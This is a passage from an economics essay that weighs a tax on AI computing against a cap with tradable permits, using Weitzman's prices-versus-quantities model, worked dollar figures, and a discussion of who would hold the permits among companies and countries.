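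The economist Martin Weitzman worked out in 1974, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, which kind of mistake costs more. Applied to AI, the answer depends on two slopes. Let $b$ be the rate at which the value of one more digital worker falls as their number grows, and $d$ the rate at which the harm from one more rises. If $v$ measures how uncertain the government is about AI's value (its variance), the expected advantage of a tax over a cap is

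$$\frac{v\,(b-d)}{2b^2}$$

A tax is better if the harm rises slowly as more AI is run, and a cap is better if it rises steeply. For example, suppose that each extra million digital workers reduces the value of the next worker by $0.10 a day. After the government sets its policy, each worker turns out to be worth $10 a day more than the government expected. A cap would keep the number of digital workers the same, while a tax would let it rise by 100 million.

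| How fast the harm from one more worker rises | Best increase | Loss under a cap | Loss under a tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly ($0.025 a day per million workers) | 80 million | $400 million a day | $25 million a day |
| Steeply ($0.40 a day per million workers) | 20 million | $100 million a day | $1.6 billion a day |

Whether a tax or a cap is better depends on the danger. If the main concern is that displaced workers will each need help, the harm may rise fairly steadily as more AI is run, and a tax would let AI expand where it is most useful. If the concern is that a rival army will suddenly have many more analysts, or that automated research will speed up beyond anyone's control, the harm might rise steeply past some point, and a cap would be safer.

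Taxes have another weakness where AI can replace a worker completely. In an earlier example, an hour of an engineer's work cost $75 and the AI that replaced it cost $5. With a tax of $30, the AI would cost $35, so the employer would still use it. The engineer would become cheaper only if the tax exceeded $70. Near that level, a small mistake in setting the tax could decide whether a whole occupation used AI. In Weitzman's terms, $b$ is close to zero for such jobs, which favours a cap.

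A tax on computing shows what users think AI is worth, because they pay it only when the work is worth more than the tax. It also raises money. A cap has both advantages if the government auctions the permits. Both policies weaken as AI becomes more efficient. If the amount of work AI did per operation roughly tripled each year, a fixed tax on computing would add only about a third as much to the cost of the same work a year later.

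A government could combine the two by setting a cap and selling extra permits at a high fixed price. Companies could then pay to exceed the cap if AI turned out to be much more valuable than expected, but people who feared a sharp threshold would not want this option. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that a rule applied equally to every sector helps but is usually not enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that they favour combining a tax on machine learning with restrictions on particular sectors. A national cap has the same weakness as a uniform tax, since companies might use their permits in the sectors where AI does the most harm.

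### Who would hold the permits

A cap can make the right to run AI very valuable. In the version of the simple model where AI can do any job, a cap of one digital worker for every ten people raises output by 5.9 percent. The digital workers' earnings equal 5.8 percent of the original output, so almost all the gain goes to whoever is allowed to run them. Without a cap, competitors would keep adding digital workers until each one's earnings fell towards the cost of running it.

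In an economy the size of the United States, with output of about $30 trillion a year, 5.8 percent is $1.7 trillion. The cap would allow 13.5 million digital workers. Running them for a 2,000-hour working year would cost $270 billion, even at $10 for each hour of human work they replaced. The permits would therefore be worth more than $1.4 trillion a year. With present AI, which can't do most jobs, they would be worth much less.

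A cap would be easiest to introduce if companies got free permits in proportion to the computing they already use, since the most powerful companies would have the least reason to object. If the cap covered only the five leading American developers, OpenAI would get 28 percent of the permits, Google DeepMind 26 percent, Anthropic 19 percent, Meta 16 percent and SpaceXAI 10 percent, based on their computing in December 2025. A new company would have to buy permits from its competitors, who could refuse to sell. Owners of existing data centres in Singapore gained in a similar way from the country's pause on new ones.

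Free permits might not make the industry more concentrated than it would otherwise become. In Epoch's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic go from a fifth of the world's AI computing to about 80 percent within five years. If the permits covered all computing and companies couldn't trade them, those two would stay at about a fifth. But a ban on trading would leave permits with companies that had little use for them, and it would be easy to evade through mergers or by renting out computing.

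Auctioning the permits would give their value to the public, which could spend it on retraining or on a dividend like the one in Plan A. Auctions would also let new companies bid. The richest companies could still win most of the permits, and might pay extra to keep permits from competitors, so the government could limit any one company's share. It could also require permit holders to sell some of their AI to outsiders, because a company with many permits might earn more by keeping its best AI to itself and competing with its former customers.

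National quotas raise the same problem between countries. Suppose a treaty fixed the world's total at 14 million H100-equivalents, the middle of Epoch's range for the end of 2025. If countries divided it according to who owned the chips, about two-thirds would belong to five American companies. If they divided it by population, the United States would get about 580,000, a third of what OpenAI alone was using. If every country got the same amount, as the middle-tier countries did under the Diffusion Rule, each would get about 72,000. Large powers would probably reject an equal split, and small countries could get rich by renting out their quotas. Countries could trade quotas, but the United States might not want to pay China for permission to run its own data centres, or to let China buy more quota.

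Within each country, the army and intelligence agencies would probably claim permits first. If the total stayed fixed, each permit they took would leave fewer for businesses and the public. A cap meant to prevent a sudden shift in power could then leave most AI labour with the government and a few companies that supply it.

Permits could also make a cap hard to remove. Permanent permits would lose most of their value when the cap ended, so companies holding them would have a reason to lobby to keep it after the danger had passed. Permits that expired every year or two would weaken that incentive and let the government correct a bad allocation.
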